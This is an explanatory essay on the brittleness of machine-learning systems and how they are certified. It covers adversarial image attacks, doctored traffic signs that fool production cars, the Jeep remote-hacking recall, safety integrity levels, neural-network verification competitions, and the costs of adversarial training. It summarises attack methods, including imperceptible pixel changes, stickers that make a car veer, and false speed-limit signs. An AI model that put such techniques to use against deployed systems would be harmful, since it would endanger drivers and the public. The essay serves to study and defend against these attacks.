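*Hacking AI* shows how little work the last of these can take. Lohn altered a photograph of a Georgetown University building that a common classifier had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes that a person would hardly notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Lohn wrote many versions of this attack in one afternoon. Each took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. However, he had an exact copy of the model. The same picture would probably fool other classifiers, but getting them all to label it a triceratops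 would be harder.

An attack on one copy of a model should also work on every identical copy. In his paper on brittleness, Lohn notes that differences between human operators give some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way. A thousand driverless cars with the same software would not have that protection.

Schneier compares attacks on models with attacks on ciphers and on computers. A spy agency that can break a cipher can record everyone's messages and decrypt them later. If it has to hack into computers instead, it must work one target at a time, and most people aren't important enough to bother with. Schneier expects attacks on models to fall in between, scaling less well than codebreaking but possibly better than hacking individual computers. Draining brake fluid scales even less well than hacking, because the attacker has to travel to each target.

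Schneier also expects most attackers to bypass the model, as they usually bypass ciphers, because the surrounding software is easier to break. For example, a thief could copy a model by sending it carefully chosen queries, but might find it easier to hack into the computer that stores it. Prompt injection, which became a concern after he wrote the essay, fits his prediction less well than sabotage and theft do, because the model itself may be the easiest way in.

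Someone who drains a car's brake fluid has to be near the car and leaves an empty reservoir, which makes the tampering easier for the driver to notice and the police to investigate. Doctoring a road sign isn't much safer for the attacker, who has to stand beside a public road and leave the evidence there. Someone attacking an online model can stay far away. Schneier considers this much safer than hacking the computer that runs the model, because the attacker is using the system in the normal way. Subtle changes help the attacker even when the attack doesn't require them because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, they are easier to deny and may let the attacker use the attack for longer.

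*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks that use doctored signs against the recognition systems in commercially sold cars. Some attacks always worked against particular functions, but success rates were much lower overall than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign's location after recognising it.

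Memory makes it harder for an attacker to hide a stop sign from a car. Suppose the car takes 30 pictures as it approaches the sign and remembers it if the model recognises it even once. If errors are independent, an attack that fools the model on 95% of pictures hides the sign for the whole approach only about 21% of the time ($0.95^{30}$). But memory also makes it easier to plant a false sign. If the model misreads only 5% of pictures as showing the false sign, the car will register it about 79% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together because successive pictures look alike, so both effects would be smaller.

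*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports much more success with false signs. In its tests, production cars passed each doctored sign ten times, with the system's memory cleared between runs. The cars displayed a false speed limit of 5 km/h or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs overall. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, and success meant that the false sign appeared on the car's display, regardless of how the car drove.

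An attack can also change how a car drives. In 2019, the Chinese technology company Tencent posted a video in which small stickers on the road made a Tesla veer while it was driving itself. *Hacking AI* opens with this case.

### The Jeep recall

In 2015, a US regulator had to decide whether a car's vulnerability to remote attack was a safety defect. Researchers had been able to send commands through a car's internal network since 2010, but critics dismissed these attacks because they seemed to require close physical access. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, showed that an attacker could send such commands remotely to an unmodified Jeep Cherokee. In a demonstration for the magazine *Wired*, they got in through the touchscreen entertainment system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes. According to Scientific American's *Recall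 Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

The manufacturer had known about the weakness since January 2014, when an outside security test found it, according to the company's chronology for the regulator (FCA US, 2015). Someone had left a communications port open by mistake, so the radio accepted commands from unknown sources. The company fixed new cars first and released an update for the others on 16 July 2015, describing it as a product improvement. On 21 July, the day *Wired* published its story, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for a safety recall. The company agreed, but its internal committee decided that the vulnerability was not a defect under US law.

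NHTSA replied in *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), where it put the number of affected vehicles at 1.4 million and wrote that it "does not agree" with the company's position. The company then told the public in FCA US's *Statement* that "No defect has been found", but its letter to owners, FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, stated that a safety defect existed. The letter is weak evidence of what the company believed, because US recall rules prescribe that wording.

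The recall makes it harder to conclude from the brake-fluid comparison that easy attacks are not the designer's problem. A car open to remote attack counted as defective, but a car whose brake fluid can be drained does not, even though draining the fluid is much easier. FCA US objected that the hack had required extensive expertise, long periods of programming and "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle", but the researchers needed that access only to develop the attack and could then use it on other cars without touching them.

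NHTSA's own criteria do not fully explain the difference. In draft guidance, NHTSA (2016) listed five factors for deciding whether a cybersecurity vulnerability is a safety defect:

- how long ago someone discovered it;
- how much expertise an attacker needs;
- how accessible knowledge of the system is;
- how long the opportunity to attack lasts;
- what equipment the attack requires.

By most of these factors, drainable brakes are worse than the Jeep's open port, since any car enthusiast with ordinary tools can drain them whenever the car is parked. The draft doesn't apply the factors to mechanical sabotage, but the comparison suggests that the two are treated differently mainly because of how many cars one attacker can reach and whether the weakness serves a purpose, rather than how easy the attack is. Mechanics need to drain brake fluid to replace it, while the Jeep's port was open by accident.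 The draft also singles out remote access to brakes, steering or acceleration as something that may require a recall.

Lohn could reply that a defect need not make a system brittle. The affected cars had been on the road for up to three years, and FCA US knew of no real attack on any of them. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and reports of suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the *Wired* story, and confirmed none, according to its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2016). A defect that caused no known failures in ordinary driving over that time is not brittleness, so the Jeep is another example of a system that is vulnerable but not brittle. It is a better example than a car with drained brake fluid, because the attacker sends commands to a working car instead of damaging it first.

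The reply succeeds, and the regulator's reasoning supports it. According to the draft guidance, a car can be defective because it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including predictable misuse. But a software weakness can be a defect without any failures if investigators already know its cause. Brittleness would usually show up in a record of failures, while the Jeep's vulnerability counted as a defect without such a record. NHTSA thus had different grounds for dealing with the two weaknesses but could order the same remedy, a recall. When NHTSA (2016) issued the final guidance that September, it postponed detailed treatment of cybersecurity but maintained that it had authority over the subject.

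This reasoning applies less clearly to a doctored road sign. The draft requires failures to be attributable to the vehicle, not to the driver or road conditions. An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign has changed the road, but the car's model makes the mistake. If people and other manufacturers' cars read the sign correctly, it would be hard to blame the road alone.

The Jeep's weakness was also much easier to repair than those of most models. The mobile network closed the port remotely within days of the story, and by July 2017, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), almost 99% of the recalled vehicles had been fixed. *Hacking AI* compares weaknesses in models to hardware faults, because developers often cannot patch them as they would ordinary software. KataGo, for example, remained vulnerable to ring attacks after its developer tried to train the weakness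 away. In that respect, an easily attacked model does resemble a car whose brake fluid can be drained, since its owner may have to live with the weakness. Unlike the car, though, an online model can be attacked remotely.

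## How is brittleness certified, and what does a certificate say about attacks?

Certifiers limit how often a system may fail in use, rather than grading its brittleness directly. A brittle system can stay within that limit if it rarely operates outside the conditions it can handle. A certificate therefore depends on an assumption about which situations the system will face, and an attacker can make that assumption false.

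When a system does a person's job, such as driving, a certifier could in principle test it as if it were a person. Drivers, pilots and nuclear plant operators must pass exams, and many must also complete supervised hours. They can lose their licences if they perform badly. Lohn finds this approach promising but expects certifiers to treat AI systems as software for now, because the standards for operators assume the operator is human.

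### Safety integrity levels

Many safety standards grade a system's functions by how much harm a failure could do. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry, ISO 26262 to cars, and DO-178C to aircraft software. IEC 61508 calls its grades safety integrity levels, and the other two use different names for similar grades. Lohn compares the grades by failure rate to give AI developers a sense of scale. The table shows the approximate limits.

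| At most one failure in | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | – | – | D |
| 100,000 hours | 1 | – | C |
| 1 million hours | 2 | A | – |
| 10 million hours | 3 | B and C | B |
| 100 million hours | 4 | D | – |
| 1 billion hours | – | – | A |

For software, these rates are only a guide. DO-178C states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures", so in practice a stricter level mainly means more thorough development and checking. For equipment that seldom operates, such as an emergency shutdown system, IEC 61508 instead limits failures per use, from 1 in 10 at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

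The strictest failure rate for aircraft comes from a rule that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the working life of an aircraft type. The fleet may make up to a billion flights in that time, averaging 90 minutes each, so the rate must be about one failure in a billion hours.

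ISO 26262 sets a car function's level using three scores. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure (how likely the dangerous situation is) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 (easy for the driver to control) to 3 (difficult or impossible). The levels correspond to the sum of these scores. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives no level. An airbag that inflates for no reason is a level D hazard, while losing both rear lights is level A.

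An attacker can change the exposure score. Suppose a camera fault would probably kill someone (3), the driver could do nothing about it (3), and the fault matters only in a very rare situation (1). The total is 7, so the function needs only level A. If an attacker can create that situation on any road at any time, exposure rises to 4 and the total to 10. The function then needs level D, which requires a failure rate a hundred times lower.

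A system can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and brakes if either detects someone. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. In the same way, a designer can build a level D function from two independent level B components, or a level C function from one level A and one level B component. But the car now brakes for the false alarms of both detectors, and some kinds of unwanted braking are also level D hazards.

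The calculation depends heavily on the detectors failing independently. If 1% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog, the car misses about one pedestrian in a million instead of one in 100 million. Attacks weaken independence further, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. Two networks might make unrelated mistakes in ordinary traffic and still both fail on the same doctored image. A camera paired with radar should do better, since the attacker has to fool two different kinds of sensor.

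### Ten images a second

When Lohn wrote in 2020, the best ImageNet classifiers got more than 10% of photographs wrong on their first guess. Even when they were allowed five guesses, they failed on more than 1%. Lohn calculated how far this was from the certified levels for a system that processes ten images a second. Such a system sees 36,000 images an hour, or 36 million in 1,000 hours. To fail only once in that time, which is enough for the most lenient aircraft level in the table, it needs an accuracy of

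$$1 - \frac{1}{36{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99999997.$$

At the most lenient safety level for cars, a vision system is allowed at most one error in 36 billion images. Lohn concludes that reliability is a bigger problem for AI than testing, since there is little point in precisely measuring a failure rate that is thousands of times too high.

The calculation is too strict, though, because it counts every misread image as a failure of the whole system. A car's camera captures the same stop sign in many successive images. Suppose the system fails only when it misreads ten in a row, and its errors are independent. A classifier with 95% accuracy would then fail about once in 300 million hours, which meets even the strictest level for cars. In practice the errors are correlated, and a well-placed sticker may make the classifier misread all ten images. The accuracy a car needs therefore lies between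 95% and the figure from the stricter calculation, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated.

### What testing can show

Even if a system is reliable enough, showing this by testing takes a very large number of trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. To support Lohn's figure of one error in 36 million images, the tester would need the system to classify about 108 million images without a mistake. That is 125 days of continuous video at ten images a second, which is expensive but possible. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

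Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion with a weaker requirement. After $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ failure-free hours is only about 50%. One way to get this result is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand. The predicted chance is then

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-2n\lambda}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-n\lambda}\,d\lambda} = \frac{1/(2n)}{1/n} = \frac{1}{2},$$

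where $\lambda$ is the failure rate per hour. Even this modest degree of confidence in a billion safe hours takes a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

They also write that the number of tests becomes "astronomical" if any test fails. That seems too strong for a single failure, which raises the number of trials needed for 95% confidence from about $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$. The larger problem is that developers will want to repair the fault, and the earlier tests are then evidence about the previous version of the system.

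Regulators do certify aircraft, so they must be relying on more than tests. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers examine the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains no faults. If they are 95% confident of this, then after $n$ hours of testing without a failure they can expect another $10n$ failure-free hours. From the tests alone, they would have only a 50% chance of another $n$. An airline can therefore be confident in the first 100,000 hours of service after only 10,000 hours of successful tests, and successful service in the first year supports the case for the second.

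Most of this confidence comes from examining the design. If there is a 95% chance that the system has no faults, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail, even before anyone tests it. In the worst case, testing for $n$ hours raises the chance of surviving the next $10n$ hours to only about 96%. This method is therefore of little use for a neural network that classifies images. Nobody can be 95% confident that such a network has no faults, because its developers have usually seen it make errors on their own test set.

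Engineers also can't certify a network in the conventional way, which is to check that the software does what its requirements demand and that any part not derived from a requirement does no harm. Nobody knows what most of a network's parameters do, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing little trust in the network and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. They admit this is difficult for a self-driving car, because a component that guards against collisions also has to perceive other vehicles and may need machine learning to do so.

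Tests also have to match how the system will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to draw inputs at random from the mix that the system will encounter and to show that the future will resemble the past. An attacker can break both conditions. For example, KataGo's years of ordinary use did not reveal that it would lose to trained adversaries.

### Certifying by degree of departure

Lohn proposes a new kind of safety integrity level for inputs that differ from the training data. A certifier would sort possible inputs into degrees such as in-distribution, near, somewhat out-of-distribution, far and very far, then set an acceptable failure rate for each. Lohn thinks rough verbal grades like those in ISO 26262 may be more useful than mathematical measures of the distance between distributions.

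If a share $w_i$ of inputs belongs to degree $i$, and the system fails on a fraction $f_i$ of them, its overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

The table works through an invented example with three degrees.

| Inputs | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 9.5 |
| Near | 4.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 49 |
| Far | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

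The system fails about 1,060 times in 10 million uses, or once in about 9,400. Far inputs make up 0.1% of uses but cause about 94% of the failures, so making the system ten times more reliable on familiar inputs would barely reduce the total.

A tester could support the overall figure with about 28,000 failure-free inputs drawn from the real mix. Supporting each rate separately takes about 3 million familiar inputs, 30,000 near ones and 30 far ones, but a certifier can reuse the separate rates when conditions change. If the system moves to a city where 1% of inputs are far, the certifier can calculate that it will fail on about one in 1,000 inputs, without repeating the tests.

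An attacker who always supplies far inputs raises the failure rate to 1 in 10, more than 900 times the certified rate. An attacker who supplies only 1% of the inputs, all of them far, raises it to about 1 in 900. The system is unchanged in both cases, and every figure in the certificate's last three columns would still be correct for the original mix of inputs.

Even 1 in 10 understates the failure rate under attack, because it is an average over all far inputs, and an attacker who finds one that works can submit it repeatedly. The attacker doesn't need far inputs either, since an adversarial example can look almost identical to a familiar photograph. A certifier would probably grade such an example as near. The system fails on only 1 in 10,000 near inputs, but the attacker can search for those failures. The certificate therefore relies on a particular mix of inputs within each degree, as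 well as a particular mix of degrees.

A system could try to detect unfamiliar inputs and avoid acting on them. Lohn considers this useful when a person can take over, but a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to act even when the scene is unfamiliar.

### Proving that no error is nearby

Formal verification doesn't require assuming a mix of inputs, at least within a small region. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in that region, such as that a network gives the same answer however an attacker changes each pixel within some limit. Testing a network with attacks can't prove this, because attacks can reveal adversarial examples but never show that there are none, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) points out. A proof also covers the network itself, whereas randomized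 smoothing covers a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

A small example shows how verifiers work. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an input $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the network gives the right answer whenever

$$m = 1.5 - \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$$

is positive. A quick check treats the two units separately. Each can reach 1, so $m$ might be as low as −0.5, and the check proves nothing. But the two units can't both reach 1 for the same $x$. If the verifier considers positive and negative values of $x$ separately, one unit is always zero in each case, so $m$ is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds. Every such split can double the number of cases, so proofs about large networks often run out of time.

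Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108.

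The difference between the winners' totals in 2025 and 2026 does not measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 winner, an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems. Many of the 2026 problems were also fairly easy, since a deliberately basic program entered as a baseline settled 46% of that year's problems.

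Most of the networks are small. The vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. One exception is VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters that Lohn also tested. Only 18 problems involve it, and some of those change only a few pixels. The language problems concern a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that reads numerical summaries of sentences. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces those summaries, so they do not show whether it would resist prompt injection.

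One of the organisers contributed image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The table shows each classifier's results on 10,000 test images, with α,β-CROWN allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. The limit is the largest change allowed to each colour value, on a scale of 255 steps.

| Network | Limit | Correct | Correct with proof | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
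| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks with these guarantees are much less accurate than an ordinary network, which classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The wider network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier produced fewer proofs for it, partly because it ran out of time more than twice as often. Ladner and colleagues describe verification time as a major bottleneck.

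Verifiers can also test robustness to natural changes, which matter more for brittleness. In one set of problems, the verifier checks whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera shifts by about 0.01 millimetres or rotates by about 0.00025 degrees. A proof for movements this small would not cover an ordinary knock to the camera.

Proofs are more useful for networks with few inputs. One set of problems involves networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so a verifier can check whole ranges of flight conditions instead of the regions around single examples. Another set requires proofs that cover every state of a simple control system within fixed limits. Such proofs protect against both accidents and attacks because they hold for every input in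 the range, no matter who chose it. They do not protect against a sensor that reports the wrong position. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, which examines how a network and the machine it controls behave together over time.

Eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026, including the winner, also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the chip in a particular car when the network's scores are nearly tied. Because of these rounding differences, the 2026 organisers checked every counterexample with the same software and stricter rules. They eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

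### One image at a time

Most of these proofs cover the inputs close to one image. Izza and Marques-Silva object that such proofs can't certify a classifier as a whole, since every useful classifier has some inputs right at its decision boundary. In the 2023 version of their paper, they conclude that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so" and call certification efforts "necessarily futile". VNN-COMP mostly uses images from existing datasets, and these images may lie far from the decision boundary.

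This goes too far. A verifier's proof that no small change to one photograph alters the model's answer still holds for that photograph, even though other inputs lie close to the decision boundary. The objection works only against someone who treats the proof as a guarantee for every input. Izza and Marques-Silva made a more moderate claim in the version published in 2025, where they call the usual experiments "invariably inconclusive" about the model's robustness and write that certification "can be ineffective".

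If 66% of 10,000 random test images have a proof, then about 66% of new images from the same source should have one too, give or take a percentage point. Izza and Marques-Silva object that developers have to infer the distribution of inputs from a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that an unlikely input can still occur. This objection is weak when the concern is accidents, because a certificate can allow for a small risk, but it is much stronger when the concern is attacks, because an attacker can start from one of the 34% of images without a proof.

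Another option is to run the verifier on every input during use and switch to a safe fallback whenever it finds no proof. This would deal with the objection about unseen inputs, but it is far too slow for a car if each image can take 1,000 seconds. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* points out another weakness. An attacker can stop the system from working normally, without causing a wrong answer, by giving it an input that the verifier can't certify. Some of these inputs are harmless, since a verifier can fail to find a proof even when there are no adversarial examples nearby.

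### Separate standards for security

Car and aircraft manufacturers follow one set of standards for accidents and another for attacks. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers its cybersecurity. In aviation, DO-178C covers software development, and DO-326A covers the process for protecting an aircraft against deliberate electronic interference.

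The security standards do not set a number of failures per hour, which makes sense because attacks have no stable natural rate. A weakness that nobody has exploited in ten years may become easy to exploit the day someone publishes the method. ISO/SAE 21434 instead asks manufacturers to rate how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. One method in the standard rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. These are close to the five factors in NHTSA's draft guidance after the Jeep recall.

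Bloomfield and Rushby write that security traditionally concerns the effect of the environment on a system, while dependability concerns the effect of the system on its environment. They treat the two together because an attack on a car's brakes, for example, involves both. The separate standards support Lohn's view that attacks are partly a separate issue from certification, but they are evidence of how industries organise their work, not of whether the weaknesses have different causes.

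This division of work suits conventional software better than neural networks. Someone can paint false markings on a runway without interfering with an aircraft's electronics, so a security team following a process designed around unauthorised electronic access could easily miss the attack. A safety team could miss it too, because misleading markings rarely appear by accident, and each team might reasonably leave the problem to the other.

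### Standards for machine learning

As of mid-2026, aviation regulators had no finished standard for certifying machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, began work on the problem in 2019. It first published a statement of concerns and a common vocabulary. Its main standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year.

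In a presentation to US regulators, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) said they aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still listed the standard as under development. The committee also plans a report on where the standard falls short for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EUROCAE's target for that draft is June 2027.

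Once training ends, many of the networks that verifiers examine give the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The EUROCAE committee's claim that AI, unlike other aircraft software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" is therefore misleading for these networks. They are hard to certify because nobody wrote down what they should do for each input, so there is no complete specification to check them against.

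Regulators are also working on the problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year project to find practical ways for manufacturers to show that they have trained a model properly, and has published the final report. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) found that it was still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence, even for promising applications such as collision avoidance.

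In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, so industry can start using it sooner. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 is the car standard that comes closest to covering brittleness, because it deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't handle the situation, such as when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

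Aviation is keeping safety and security separate for machine learning as well. EUROCAE's committee plans a separate report on the information security of AI systems, with a draft due by the end of 2026. A manufacturer that follows ED-324 may therefore need another source of guidance on attacks.

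## How much protection do robust design and testing give against attacks?

Robust design makes attacks harder but rarely rules them out, and tests measure resistance only to the attacks that testers try. The most heavily studied attacks make small changes to an image's pixels, and they still cause the best networks to misclassify about a quarter of images. Developers can sometimes get more protection by changing the system around the model so that an attacker has less access to the model or gains less from fooling it.

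### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes an attack part of the training procedure. For each batch of labelled images, the training program:

1. adds a small random change to every image;
2. attacks each image with projected gradient descent, often in about ten small shifts of the pixels;
3. adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.

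In symbols, the program looks for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is the attack, which searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss $L$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and the minimum is the training, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The program has to repeat the attack for every batch because images that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

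In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Both rely on the same calculation of how the loss changes, which is done for the parameters in training and for the input in an attack.

Each shift of the pixels takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten shifts and one adjustment takes about 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the increase at 100 to more than 1,000 times. The shifts alone can't account for that, so the rest would have to come from larger networks, longer training or extra data.

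Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary networks. Nearly all the robust models were matched to a network of the same or a related design. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the averages. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. A "step" is 1/255 of a colour value's range.

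| Images | Largest change allowed | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The losses are approximate because about half of the comparisons pair a robust model with an ordinary one of a related design, not the same design. On ImageNet the designs all match exactly, but Bunzel used scores from ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, so the true loss there may be larger. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

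The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Its accuracy falls to 75.3% under attacks that change pixel values by up to 8 steps. Carlini recalled that the trend in 2020 suggested accuracy under attack would reach about 90% within a few years, but the best results then levelled off, even though researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

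A developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for protection against attacks. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), raising one training setting lowered two networks' accuracy on clean images and raised their accuracy under attack. But the gain may not extend to other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues reduced a defended MNIST network to 0% accuracy once they stopped limiting changes to the background. The effect on ordinary robustness is mixed, since adversarial training helps with some kinds of blur but makes networks worse in fog.

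### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues offer a simple model for deciding whether to accept these costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and an error on an attacked input costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive when

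$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z).$$

The left side is the ordinary model's expected cost per input, and the right side is the robust model's. Subtracting $c_n(1-p)(1-A)$ from both sides and collecting the terms in $z$ gives $c_a pA = z\,[c_n(1-p) + c_a p]$, so the break-even loss of accuracy is

$$z = \frac{c_a\,pA}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

Suppose that an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. If errors caused by attacks do the same harm as ordinary errors, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust CIFAR-10 models lose far more, 7.6 points on average. If errors caused by attacks are 100 times as harmful as ordinary errors, the acceptable loss rises to about 48 points.

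The second case is plausible. Raff and colleagues point out that a bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. They advise most companies against building a robust model, but this advice depends heavily on $p$ and on the ratio of $c_a$ to $c_n$. With 1% of inputs attacked, even a loss of 7.6 points is worthwhile once an attack costs about 8.6 times as much as an ordinary error.

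The cost of training makes robust models less attractive. If robust training adds a cost $D$ per input, and both kinds of error cost the same amount $c$, the break-even point is

$$c = \frac{D}{pA - z}.$$

Raff and colleagues derive this from an equation that was published with a minus sign where it needs a plus, but the result is correct. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model handles 100 million inputs before the company retrains it, so $D$ is one cent. If robust training lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, it pays for itself only if each error costs more than about $2.22. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 points, it never pays for itself.

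Assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds makes the robust model look better than it should. Raff and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time. At a 33% success rate, a loss of 7.6 points is worthwhile only if an attack does about 37 times as much harm as an ordinary error, compared with 8.6 times if every attack succeeds.

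The assumption about the robust model is also generous. On average, the CIFAR-10 models in the table's first row misclassified about 47% of images under attack and 13% of clean ones. If the robust model fails under 47% of attacks and the ordinary model fails under all of them, an attack would have to do about 14 times as much harm as an ordinary error to justify using the robust model.

The equation uses the same $p$ for both models, so it leaves out attackers who give up when they find that a model is robust. Even if every attacker who found this gave up, the required cost ratio would fall only from 8.6 to about 7.7, because most attacks on the robust model already fail in the equation.

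A robust model gives less protection against attackers who can try again. If each attempt has a 47% chance of success, an attacker who needs only one success will get it in about two attempts on average. The robust model then only delays the harm, unless each attempt is expensive or risky for the attacker.

Deterrence from outside the model, such as the threat of prosecution, reduces $p$ for both models and so weakens the case for a robust one. If deterrence cut attacks from 1% of inputs to 0.1%, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the hundredfold case would fall from 48 points to about 9.

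### Protection outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that many companies can reduce the number of attacks more cheaply by changing the system around the model. To guard against poisoning, a developer can cryptographically sign each training example together with its label, so that any later change to either one invalidates the signature. An attacker then has to tamper with the data before it reaches the labellers or get a job as a labeller. Even then, the developer can return to an earlier version. Signing doesn't help if the data was already bad before it was signed, which is a risk with text from the open web.

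A company can make evasion harder by requiring a credit card from anyone who queries the model, adding handwritten rules that an attacker would also have to get past, or retraining the model every few months so that old attacks are less likely to work.

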